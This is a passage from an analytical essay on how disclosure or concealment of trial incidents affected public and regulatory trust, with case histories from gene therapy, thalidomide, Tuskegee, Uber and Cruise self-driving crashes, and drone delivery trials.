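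In spring 2002 a routine check found that one boy had too many T cells of one kind. By the end of August the number was very high and he had symptoms. The virus had inserted itself near a gene that can drive cells to multiply, a danger that scientists had known about but thought very unlikely. Fischer told health authorities in France and abroad, and the news came out in September. On October 3 the French agency announced that the trial was on hold and said the doctors had informed the other families and the scientific community as soon as they detected the complication. The public learned of the illness about five weeks after the symptoms appeared, and several months after the first abnormal blood result.

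The FDA halted three similar American trials. Its advisers met in October and recommended restarting them because the benefits outweighed the risks, but none had restarted when a second child fell ill. The FDA learned of this case on December 20. Science (2003) reported that Fischer had asked colleagues around the world to keep it confidential until he had spoken to the families of all the children in the trial. He had still not announced the case publicly when the journal went to press in January.

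On January 14, 2003, the FDA suspended 27 more trials, which Pollack (2003, *Gene Therapy Trials Halted*) called the largest action of its kind in gene therapy. Together with the three earlier suspensions, this stopped about 15% of the gene therapy trials under way in the United States, including some for AIDS and cancer, although the agency had no evidence that any American patient had developed the condition. The next month, FDA advisers concluded that doctors should try gene therapy for X-SCID only when a child had no other treatment option (Coghill, 2003, *FDA Panel Says Gene Therapy For SCID Should Be Last Resort*).

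Prompt disclosure therefore did not keep trials from stopping. More trials stopped after the leukaemias than after the FDA's action against Wilson's institute, which had at most seven gene therapy trials. In 1999 and 2000, officials, journalists and the Gelsinger family asked who had known what, and the government brought charges. In 2003, regulators and scientists instead argued mainly about how large the risk was and which patients should still take it. The FDA offered to consider lifting the suspension for individual trials in life-threatening diseases if doctors fully informed the patients and monitored them closely.

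Scientists expected the field to recover. Joseph Glorioso, president of the American Society of Gene Therapy, told Pollack that he did not think the setback would kill it, but his profession depended on the field's survival.

The two cases also differed in many ways besides openness. The French treatment worked, and the children's parents had watched them recover from a disease that would otherwise have killed them. Gelsinger was reasonably well and had nothing to gain. The first French boy was alive and under treatment when the news broke. Scientists had discussed the danger of leukaemia beforehand, and American regulators had spent three years tightening their rules because of Gelsinger. Any of these differences could explain a calmer reaction, even if the doctors' candour had no effect.

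Openness includes deciding whom to tell first. In December, Fischer asked for silence about a second leukaemia so that the parents would not learn of it from the news. He delayed the public announcement for weeks in order to inform the people at risk. Neither Science nor Pollack reported any complaint from the families about the delay.

### Sarepta and the third death

Sarepta Therapeutics, an American company, faced a similar decision in 2025 and told the public much later in the sequence. It sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Two teenage boys who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after receiving it. Their deaths were public by June, when the company stopped supplying the therapy to patients who could no longer walk.

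A third patient, a 51-year-old man, then died of liver failure in an early trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy, for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. Sarepta (2025) wrote in a letter to Duchenne families that it had reported his condition to the FDA on June 20, when doctors judged it life-threatening, and his death on July 3. It had also told clinicians and the leaders of patient organisations.

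On a July 16 call, Sarepta told investors that it would cut 500 jobs and end most of its limb-girdle gene therapies, including the one the man had received. Nobody from the company mentioned his death. The trade publication BioCentury broke the news late the next day, in *Third death from a Sarepta gene therapy* (2025). Chief executive Douglas Ingram then told investors that he had left the death out because it was "neither material nor central to the topics at hand". He argued that companies normally discuss trial results in the context of all the data, which Sarepta did not yet have.

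Investors disagreed, and by midday on July 18 the share price had fallen by more than 33%, according to Fierce Biotech's *Analysts demand transparency after Sarepta's roundabout disclosure of 3rd patient death*. One analyst called the death "highly material". Several asked whether there were other undisclosed deaths, and managers repeatedly said there were none. Analysts at William Blair warned that patients might hesitate to use Elevidys and that investors would distrust a company that had kept quiet on the call. They treated these as separate harms, the first to competence trust and the second to honesty trust. We cannot tell from the fall in the share price how much each contributed, especially since the head of the FDA said the same day that he was considering whether Elevidys should stay on the market.

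That evening the FDA announced that it had put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on hold and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, arguing that there was no new safety information about patients who could still walk and that the man had received a different product at a different dose. The FDA pointed out that both therapies used the same type of virus. By July 22 the company had agreed to stop. By July 30 it had resumed shipments for patients who could walk, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). The FDA had recommended this after investigators concluded that the therapy had not caused the death of a boy in Brazil. Shipments for patients who could not walk remained on hold.

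The FDA justified its action entirely by the danger to patients and did not mention the investor call. The timing suggests that publicity mattered too, because the agency had known of the third death for fifteen days and acted one day after journalists reported it, though it may have needed two weeks to review the case. Either way, telling the regulator on time did not protect Sarepta, just as it had not protected the researchers who reported their adverse events only to the FDA before 2000.

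### Patients who did not know

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, many of them born without fully formed limbs. Americans often remember the episode as a success for the FDA, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer there, refused to approve the drug.

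While the application was pending, the manufacturer Richardson-Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 American patients in what the company called clinical trials. At least 207 of these patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities. These figures come from the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Time's contemporary report, *The Thalidomide Disaster*, gives the number of doctors as 1,231 and notes that the earlier estimate had been about 100.

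Many of the patients and some of the doctors did not know what the drug was. Pulse Uganda's *The unseen survivors of thalidomide want to be heard* (2024) describes how an earlier company, Smith, Kline & French, tested thalidomide under a code number in 1956 and 1957, at first without telling doctors what it was. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, a summary of a book by Jennifer Vanderbes, puts the number of unwitting patients across several firms in the tens of thousands.

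Manufacturers had withdrawn thalidomide in Germany and Britain in late 1961, but most Americans first heard of its dangers on July 15, 1962, when the Washington Post published a front-page story about Kelsey. Senator Estes Kefauver had alerted the press partly to rescue a drug bill that, as he later said, was losing momentum in Congress. Congress passed the bill that year as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required drug makers to prove that a medicine worked before selling it. The law also required researchers to obtain consent from people receiving experimental drugs, with some exceptions.

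Thalidomide is the medical case in which discovery of an undisclosed trial most clearly preceded a new law. Public figures expressed outrage that the tablets had been distributed, and the law's consent rule directly addressed that grievance. But the same news stories described thousands of injured babies in Europe, and Kefauver had written a bill before the public had heard of the tablets. The hidden trial may have affected what the law contained more than whether one passed.

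In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Alabama and left them untreated, even after penicillin became the standard cure. The men believed they were receiving medical care. A newspaper revealed the study in 1972, which lets economists study how the news affected people who had never taken part.

*Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (Alsan and Wanamaker, 2016) estimates how the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee syphilis study affected Black men's health. Alsan and Wanamaker reasoned that the news should have affected older Black men most, especially those living near Tuskegee, so they compared changes in these men's health and use of medical care after 1972 with changes in other groups and places. They found more mistrust of medicine, fewer visits to doctors and higher mortality. They estimated that the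 disclosure reduced a 45-year-old Black man's life expectancy by up to about a year and a half, which would account for roughly a third of the gap in life expectancy between Black and white men in 1980.

If that is right, exposing one hidden trial led to many more deaths than the trial itself, because people who had not been in it avoided doctors who had nothing to do with it. *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a critique in Econ Journal Watch, disputes the finding. It accepts that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have created mistrust, but argues that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and that the data give no credible evidence of a rise in Black men's deaths.

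Estimates based on geography are fragile, because anything else that changed differently for older Black men near Tuskegee in the 1970s could be mistaken for an effect of the news. Tuskegee was also not the only reason for mistrust. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, connects Black patients' misgivings with a long history of medical exploitation. The evidence that the scandal damaged trust is stronger than the evidence for the number of years of life lost. Neither the damaged trust nor the lost years can be attributed to secrecy alone, since the government had also denied sick men a cure.

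### Public opinion and the official response

Opinion polls show strong public support for gene therapy, in contrast to the record of suspensions and lawsuits. In the March of Dimes' *America* (1992), a Harris poll taken seven years before Gelsinger died, 87% of about 1,000 Americans approved of changing human cells to cure a usually fatal disease. In the Pacific Research Institute's *National Poll* (2019), 83% supported further work on cell and gene therapy, and 6% opposed it.

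The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2019 question was commissioned by a think tank, described gene therapy as an effort to find cures and did not mention risks. A review of 17 polls over thirty years is more representative. *What the man in the street thinks about human enhancement* (Cook, 2016) summarises the review, which found that Americans supported gene therapy for people with serious diseases but opposed altering embryos. *Science and Technology*, a chapter of a 2006 US government survey of science, reports that confidence in scientists also remained high despite controversies such as cloning.

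These pollsters did not ask the same question shortly before and shortly after September 1999, so their results would not show a sharp drop in support that faded within a year or two. Their questions were also about the technology in general, while the scandal concerned how particular researchers treated their volunteers. A person could approve of gene therapy and still refuse to join a trial at the University of Pennsylvania.

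Low awareness may account for part of the stability. *Public perceptions and willingness to accept somatic gene therapy*, a recent survey of the public in Flanders, found that most participants were unfamiliar with gene therapy but generally favourable to it, even though it is experimental. Clear information increased their acceptance. A systematic review, *Patient and public perspectives on cell and gene therapies*, found that information generally had the same effect on patients. The information in these studies explained a treatment and did not report an accident, so the results do not show how people would respond to news of a death.

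Scientists, investors and officials reacted far more strongly. Zimmer reports that the number of American gene therapy trials fell from 91 in 1999 to 34 in 2001. Zimmer calls these ongoing trials, but they are probably new ones, since Pollack counted about 200 under way in January 2003. The decline coincided with the collapse of technology shares in 2000, which wiped out much of the money available to biotechnology companies. Wilson told Scientific American's *Gene therapy* in 2009 that Gelsinger's death "clearly was a precipitating event", but that the field was heading for trouble anyway because scientists had begun human trials before they knew enough. Wilson has an obvious interest in that view, though the long record of trials with little benefit supports it.

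Officials justified some of the new rules by predicting how the public would react. In 2000 Donna Shalala, the US health secretary, warned that support for gene therapy would "evaporate" if the government could not guarantee patients' safety. The polls show no sign that it did, though Shalala's reforms may be part of the reason.

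## Case histories from self-driving cars

Jesse Gelsinger had signed a consent form, though an incomplete one. Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's test car hit in Tempe in 2018, had not agreed to take part in a trial. Neither had the woman whom a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged along a San Francisco street in 2023. The Tempe crash was public at once, but residents knew little about the trial behind it. San Franciscans knew that Cruise's cars were on their streets, but the company left the dragging out of its reports.

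### What Arizona asked of Uber

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, opened the state's roads to self-driving cars with an executive order in August 2015. The NTSB reported that the order's only condition on the cars' operation was that somebody, inside the vehicle or elsewhere, should direct the vehicle's movement if necessary. The order also told state agencies to support the tests, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. When Uber moved test cars from California in December 2016, the Arizona Department of Transportation advertised the lack of special permits as one of the state's attractions in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016).

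A second order followed on March 1, 2018, seventeen days before Herzberg died. Companies that tested cars with nobody inside now had to state in writing that the cars met a few basic requirements, but the department had no process for checking these statements. Uber's cars always carried an operator, so the company filed nothing before or during its tests in Tempe.

Whether this was a secret trial became a political question ten days after the crash, when the Guardian published emails between Uber and the governor's staff. In August 2016, an Uber executive had told one of Ducey's aides that tests would start that weekend. The executive wrote that because the cars would have safety drivers, they "won't look much different from what's already on the road", and asked for someone "discreet" in the Phoenix police whom Uber could tell. CBS News' *Emails reveal Uber's cozy relationship with Arizona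 governor* reported that Uber began these tests without informing the public.

Governor Ducey's spokesman called the allegation of secret testing "100 percent false". Gizmodo reported that he cited as evidence a newspaper article from the same month that mentioned companies were already testing self-driving cars on Arizona's roads. Ducey had also welcomed Uber's cars at the state Capitol in front of reporters, and rode in one in April 2017.

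A reporter for the Phoenix television station 12 News thought the self-driving cars were hardly a secret, but pointed out that Arizona did not require operators to report on their test drives, safety or performance. The state's committee on self-driving cars had met once.

The companies' test cars were not equally good. After the crash, the New York Times reported that Uber was falling short of its target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, averaged 5,600 miles. The two figures may not describe the same kind of driving, but they are so far apart that a resident would have wanted to know them. Yet a person could follow the news closely and still not know which test cars needed frequent human intervention.

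### Why the car did not stop

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 45 mph. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then kept changing the classification, at times to a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

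The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second when only hard braking could avoid a collision, to prevent violent stops after false alarms and give the human operator time to take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash, not just to reduce the force of the impact.

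The Volvo that Uber modified came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during tests because the system's radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations later suggested that the unmodified car might have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

All of this left Herzberg's safety to the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again one second before it. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's own crossing as contributing factors.

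Uber put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, then cut the crew to one, which let it run more cars. In the months before the crash, it caught 18 operators using their phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Cameras filmed every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's.

Nobody standing by the road could have seen any of these weaknesses. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators routinely met people crossing in the middle of the block, and the company trained them for it with motorised dummies. Uber therefore knew about the hazard, yet it ran software that could not anticipate it. Pedestrians would not have learned this from a notice announcing the tests. The public in Tempe did not know how badly the trial was going, which mattered more than whether they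 knew it was taking place.

### What followed for Uber and for the rules

Uber stopped its road tests everywhere the next day. A week later Ducey suspended its permission to test in Arizona, citing safety concerns and "disturbing" video of the crash. The emails came out two days after that, so public anger about secret testing cannot explain the suspension. Arizona's Democratic Party then accused the governor of violating residents' trust. This shows how quickly concern about a dangerous car can turn into accusations that officials were dishonest, though an opposition party is likely to criticize a governor anyway.

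The emails had little visible effect on policy. In October 2018 Ducey set up an institute to research self-driving cars and advise on rules. His chief of staff told the Arizona Daily Star that allowing the tests had not been wrong. By late 2019 Arizona had changed none of its testing requirements, and companies could still test there as Uber had. In 2021 the legislature wrote much of the March 2018 order into law, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

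Pennsylvania, where Uber's self-driving unit had its headquarters, reacted more strongly than Arizona, where Herzberg died. In July 2018 Pennsylvania's transport department published guidance that asks companies for a safety plan, and members of the task force behind it told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced them. Companies don't have to apply for a permit under the guidance, but all six testing in the state had done so by the time of the NTSB's report, and the department asked each of them for more information. Officials there think companies want the permit because it shows that the state approves of their testing. If they are right, a company can benefit from having its trial inspected.

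Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, a month after publishing a safety report. It tested on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in the car and Volvo's emergency braking left on. Two years later it transferred its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in that company. The crash was only one reason. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, reported that the unit was burning about $500 million a year and that investors had been urging a change of strategy. They also mentioned a lawsuit by Waymo and the industry's realization that the technology would take far longer than it had promised.

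Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone.

Other companies slowed their plans after Herzberg's death, NHPR reported, which fits the idea that one operator's accident harms the others. The harm did not last for every company. By late 2020, Waymo had driven millions of miles in more than two dozen cities and had raised $2.25 billion that year.

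### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

San Francisco's robotaxis operated openly. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, approved paid rides in driverless cars run by Cruise and Waymo (CPUC, 2023). Cruise is a borderline example of a trial because it sold rides while also holding a state permit for driverless testing. The case is still useful, because ignorance of the cars' existence cannot have influenced what happened next.

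On the evening of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Cruise staff briefed officials the next day, and accounts of those meetings conflict. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise showed the agency a video that ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the complete video several times. The California Highway Patrol, whose officers had attended the meeting, supported the DMV's account.

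Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm concluded that staff had meant to play the whole video but that connection problems had sometimes prevented it. It also found that staff never described the dragging aloud because they preferred to let the "video speak for itself" (Fortune, 2024). Some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who were briefing the regulators.

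Cruise had less excuse for what it told the public. It showed journalists an incomplete video because, the lawyers found, it was fixated on shifting the blame to the human driver. That driver had caused the first impact and fled, so Cruise's account was true but incomplete. Anyone who relied on it would have thought the robotaxi had simply been unlucky.

Cruise's staff tried to show the video to officials at NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, on October 3, but the section with the dragging did not play. Later that day the company sent them a full copy and filed the written report that federal rules require within a day of learning of such a crash. Neither that report nor the ten-day update on October 11 mentioned the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described it in a report on November 3, a month after sending the agency the full video.

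Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders and employees had not intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). However, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, reports that Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and there is reason to be cautious about both, since Cruise was paying the law firm and a company may accept a charge in a settlement to avoid a trial. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the first day, which does not look like a plan to hide the dragging, but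 it repeated the omission eight days later, which is much harder to blame on a bad connection.

### The suspension and the penalties

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing on October 24, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The regulator had lost trust in both Cruise's competence and its honesty, and its order gave a ground for each. The first was that the cars were not safe, since a car that moves off with a person underneath it may be unable to respond properly to accidents involving pedestrians. The second was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing that the car had moved.

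Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide and, about a month after the crash, recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported. Carscoops reported that nine senior figures left, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and that the company cut 24% of its staff.

The fines took longer to arrive:

- In June 2024 the CPUC fined Cruise $112,500. This was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company had withheld the full story. Cruise had proposed $75,000, and the CPUC had asked it to explain why it should not pay more.
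- In September 2024 NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise also had to send the agency regular reports on its mileage, software changes and traffic violations. When Cruise checked its older crash reports, it found four more that needed extra detail.
- In November 2024 the company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise cooperated and improved its compliance.

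These penalties total about $2.1 million, which is small compared with the loss of the San Francisco service. When the CPUC announced its fine, NBC Bay Area reported that Cruise's permit to carry passengers would remain suspended, with no date for its return. By November the company had resumed testing in Arizona, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business the next month, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

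### The two crashes compared

| | Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | One pedestrian killed | One pedestrian injured, after a human driver hit her first |
| What people knew about the trial | That such cars were in Arizona, but not how Uber's performed, and there was little or no notice on the route | That driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers |
| What people knew about the incident | The death and video of the crash, within days | The collision, but at first not the dragging |
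| How the rest emerged | Journalists, public records and the NTSB's investigation | Another agency told the DMV, which then asked for the full video |
| Official response | Arizona suspended Uber's tests but did not change its rules; Pennsylvania wrote guidance | California suspended Cruise's permits; state and federal agencies fined it |
| Action against the company | No criminal charge | About $2.1 million in penalties and a deferred prosecution |
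| Did the service survive? | Tests resumed on a small scale after nine months; Uber gave up the unit in 2020 | Some testing resumed; the robotaxi business closed |

Cruise, which injured someone and left out part of the story, fared worse with regulators than Uber, which killed someone. Officials may punish concealment more than harm, as White and Eiser's experiments with imaginary risk managers would lead us to expect, but the difference could also come from the states' laws. California required companies to apply for permits and report their crashes, so Cruise could break a reporting rule and lose its permit. Arizona did not require test reports, so Uber could not have filed a misleading one.

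The cases also differ in who could be blamed. The Uber car had a person at the wheel, and the courts punished only her. The Cruise car was empty, so officials could hold only the company responsible for its behaviour.

Waymo is a better comparison than Uber because it had received the same approval as Cruise for paid driverless rides in San Francisco, from the same commission on the same day. The DMV suspended only Cruise, and Waymo went on carrying passengers in the city. At least among regulators, distrust was limited to the company that had earned it, unlike in gene therapy, where many researchers had failed to report harms. Opinion surveys would be needed to show whether residents distinguished between the two companies as carefully.

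We can't know what would have happened if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning. The DMV's safety ground for suspension would still have applied, and it might have been enough on its own. But Cruise had a software update ready within about a month, and it was still receiving fines for incomplete reporting a year later. I think candour could have shortened the crisis but not prevented it.

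### What companies report now

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that every company testing on public roads be required to submit a safety assessment to NHTSA, which would judge whether the safeguards were adequate. At the time these assessments were voluntary, and NHTSA had no process for evaluating them. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes. This was less than the NTSB had wanted, since officials learn of a failure from these reports only after it has happened.

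The order requires a written account of what happened before, during and after each crash. The information Cruise omitted belonged in this part of the form. Waymo now publishes data on its crashes, while Tesla has withheld the narratives from the public versions of its reports, so outsiders can count Tesla's reported crashes but cannot easily judge what the car did in them.

A company may have commercial reasons for keeping a narrative confidential. The regulator can still read it, but outsiders cannot, as with the FDA's confidential gene therapy reports. In Cruise's case, publishing the narrative would not have been enough, because the company's own account was misleading. Officials found the truth by comparing that account with a video and with what another agency knew.

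California's annual reports on how often a human or the system itself ends self-driving mode show another weakness of published numbers. The NTSB noted critics' concern that these reports create a bad incentive. A company can improve its figure by letting the car continue longer in doubtful situations, while a cautious company that hands control back early looks worse. A resident comparing two firms by this number might choose the more dangerous one. The same problem affects the comparison between Uber's 13 miles and Waymo's 5,600, though caution alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

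In November 2024, California's CPUC (2024) allowed its staff to adapt reporting requirements as the industry develops.

### Marking the cars

Crash reports reach regulators and journalists, but pedestrians need to know about a trial while they are at the kerb. The simplest way to tell them is to mark the car. Uber said its vehicles would not look much different from the rest of the traffic, which shows why a mark might be necessary. A test car with a person behind the wheel can pass for an ordinary one, unlike a robotaxi with a visibly empty driver's seat.

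A mark on the car could have helped Herzberg only if she had seen the car, was counting on a driver to brake, and could read the mark at night from a few hundred feet. The NTSB could not establish whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake for her, and it thought that drugs had possibly impaired her judgement. A mark would have been more useful earlier, to people who lived near the route and could have asked the city what the cars were doing there.

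The main objection to marking test cars is that people may treat them differently. Drivers might cut in front of a marked car because they expect it to give way, and pedestrians might step out to see whether it stops. This could be dangerous, and it would spoil the test, since engineers want to know how the car handles normal behaviour. The objection is serious, but medicine rejected a similar argument long ago. Patients in a drug trial may also behave differently because they know they are in one, and researchers deal with this by telling patients about the trial but hiding which treatment each one receives.

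A mark on a car also does little for trust in the company's honesty unless people can use it to find out more. A number that leads to the car's permit, the name of the responsible agency and the car's crash reports would let a bystander check the company's claims, which a logo alone does not. San Franciscans could easily recognise a Cruise car, but in the first days after the crash they had no such way of finding out that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

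## Case histories from drones and open-air trials

San Franciscans already knew about Cruise's trial, but the company concealed part of an incident that injured a woman. It is hard to say how much of the backlash came from the injury and how much from the concealment. Drone tests and open-air experiments help separate the two, because several caused public disputes without injuring anybody.

### A drone crash near a playgroup

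Switzerland's postal service, Swiss Post, announced in a 2017 press release that it would fly laboratory samples between two hospitals in Lugano, using drones from the American company Matternet and with the aviation regulator's approval. The service later spread to other cities. In January 2019 a drone carrying a blood sample fell into Lake Zurich. Matternet modified its drones after investigators found a short circuit, and flights resumed on April 15, Swissinfo reported.

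On May 9 another drone crashed in a Zurich wood. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2390* explains that the drone's safety system released a parachute about a minute after take-off, but the connecting rope broke and the drone fell without slowing. Children from a forest playgroup and two kindergarten teachers were about 50 metres away, and none of them heard the alarm meant to warn people below. The drone weighed about 10 kg and could easily have killed a child.

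Swiss Post suspended all its drone flights after the crash. Swissinfo's first report did not mention the kindergarten children nearby, so some of the public may not have realised how close the drone had come to them. By August, Aviation Today (2019) was reporting that the drone had crashed near a kindergarten group and that the programme had made more than 3,000 successful deliveries.

Swiss Post then appointed a board of aviation specialists, who approved a restart and recommended an independent oversight body, more Swiss Post control over Matternet's operations, and a head of safety at Matternet. Swiss Post announced that flights would resume in Lugano on January 27, 2020. The board also judged that safety standards had been high before the crashes, which is too favorable given the broken rope.

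Swiss Post ran the programme until the end of 2022, then handed it over to Matternet. Swiss Post said it could not use the drones widely enough or make a profit with the technology and regulations of the time, and it did not mention the crashes. The hospitals could keep buying the service from Matternet.

This publicised trial resumed after two crashes, one of them nearly a disaster, and a pause of more than eight months. Openness may have helped, but so may the medical purpose, the reputation of a national postal service and the luck that nobody was hurt.

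### Amazon's crashes in Oregon

Amazon's delivery drone tests at a range in Pendleton, Oregon, were no secret, but the number of crashes was hard to find out. According to OPB's *Amazon drone deliveries nearly ready for prime time* (2022), reporters had to request incident reports from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to count them. They identified ten crashes since 2018 that were serious enough for a federal report, nearly all involving Amazon's drone. It weighed about 85 pounds, almost four times as much as the Swiss drone.

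One Amazon drone crash started a fire in an Oregon field (Massie, 2022, *Amazon delivery drone sparked fire when it crashed into Oregon field*). Amazon replied that its test flights had never injured anyone. A former employee who had raised safety concerns asked Fortune (2022) how the company could expand the tests to more communities when it knew about the problems. Amazon denied that it had dismissed him for speaking up. According to DroneDJ's *Amazon reportedly stalled FAA inquiries into delivery drone crashes*, Business Insider reporters had read FAA officials' accounts of how Amazon delayed their investigations.

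It is unclear how much people living near the range had heard about particular crashes before 2022. The FAA told Fortune that its test approvals include conditions to protect people and property on the ground. But as with Uber in Tempe, residents could know that tests were happening and still know almost nothing about how well they were going.

After the revelations, Amazon said the crashes involved a model it had since retired, and it kept preparing to deliver in California. In October 2025 two of its newer drones hit a crane near Phoenix, Arizona, and one reportedly caught fire on the ground. Amazon planned to restart deliveries two days after the collision, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). *Flying* reported that another drone later hit an apartment building in Texas, and that a resident filmed the scene and shared the video.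 Industry groups such as AOPA, which represents private pilots, have cited these crashes to argue against a federal rule that would greatly expand commercial drone flights.

The reports of delayed investigations damaged Amazon's reputation for honesty, at least among the journalists who covered them, but its drone programme kept growing. This was probably because the early crashes happened over fields at a test range and injured nobody. When drones fly over people's homes, a company can't keep a crash between itself and the regulator for long.

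### Noise in Canberra

In 2018 Wing, a sister company of Google, tested drones that delivered small orders in Bonython, a suburb of Canberra. Residents knew about the drones because they saw them fly over their houses. No accident set off the dispute that followed. People complained mainly about noise and privacy, and more than a thousand signed a petition.

The ACT Legislative Assembly (2019), the parliament of the Australian Capital Territory, set up an inquiry in November 2018. Its committee received 151 submissions and heard from 26 witnesses. During the inquiry, Wing ended the Bonython trial and moved to Mitchell, in the north of the city, where it began regular deliveries in April 2019. The federal government then agreed to review how its aircraft noise rules applied to drones, Riotact reported.

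Both sides claimed that most residents agreed with them. A Wing executive told the inquiry that 60% of the feedback the company had received from 119 residents was positive, according to Canberra Daily. The campaign group Bonython Against Drones said that about 80% of the residents it had canvassed while collecting signatures objected. Neither figure comes from a random sample, and customers were more likely to write to Wing, while angry neighbours were more likely to stop for a petition. Wing also said that 160 people had signed up for the trial, but Sheather, a resident, told the inquiry that many of them never used the service, or ordered once and were put off by the noise.

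Before it moved, Wing ran a publicity campaign in the northern suburbs (Riotact covered it), and opponents there formed their own group. The company's notice gave residents time to organise, which is a drawback of openness, although they would soon have heard the drones anyway.

The inquiry still found gaps in the information available to the public. *Wings* (barnoldlaw, 2019) reproduces the inquiry's first recommendation, that the local government should publish more information about Wing, including a direct link to the exemption that allowed it to fly. More information might have answered some questions about safety and privacy, but it would not have reduced the drones' noise.

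### The New Jersey sightings

Starting on November 18, 2024, people in New Jersey reported large numbers of unexplained drones at night. Mayors demanded answers from the federal government. The Washington Times (2025) reported that some people feared a foreign power was spying on military bases, while others guessed that their own government was testing something. The Biden administration said it had found no sinister source, but speculation continued. Authorities temporarily restricted flights in parts of the state.

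On January 28, 2025, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the FAA had authorised the drones "for research and various other reasons". KTSM Radio's *White House Says Most Of Mystery Drones In New Jersey Had FAA* (2025) also reports that hobbyists and private individuals flew many of them. Leavitt said curiosity had made the situation worse over time.

No accident had occurred in this case, so the alarm came from ignorance alone. Authorisation did not prevent it, because a permit in a federal agency's files did not help mayors answer residents who called about lights in the sky. In terms of Kasperson and colleagues' theory, local officials, journalists and neighbours had no answer, so they supplied their own explanations, many of them frightening.

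However, the case is weaker evidence about undisclosed trials than it looks. Action News Jax noted that Leavitt did not explain what the research was, so nobody outside the government can tell which sightings, if any, were part of a trial. There was also no surge of anger after the explanation, or at least none that would let us compare how people react to a hidden trial and to an unknown threat.

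### Modified mosquitoes on Grand Cayman

In autumn 2009 the British company Oxitec and the Cayman Islands' Mosquito Research and Control Unit released genetically modified male mosquitoes, which do not bite, on Grand Cayman. The males were meant to mate with wild females without producing surviving offspring, which would reduce the mosquito population and so reduce dengue fever. A larger release followed from May to October 2010 over 16 hectares. By August the area had 80% fewer mosquitoes than a neighbouring one, according to Cayman News Service's *Genetically modified mosquitoes released in Cayman*.

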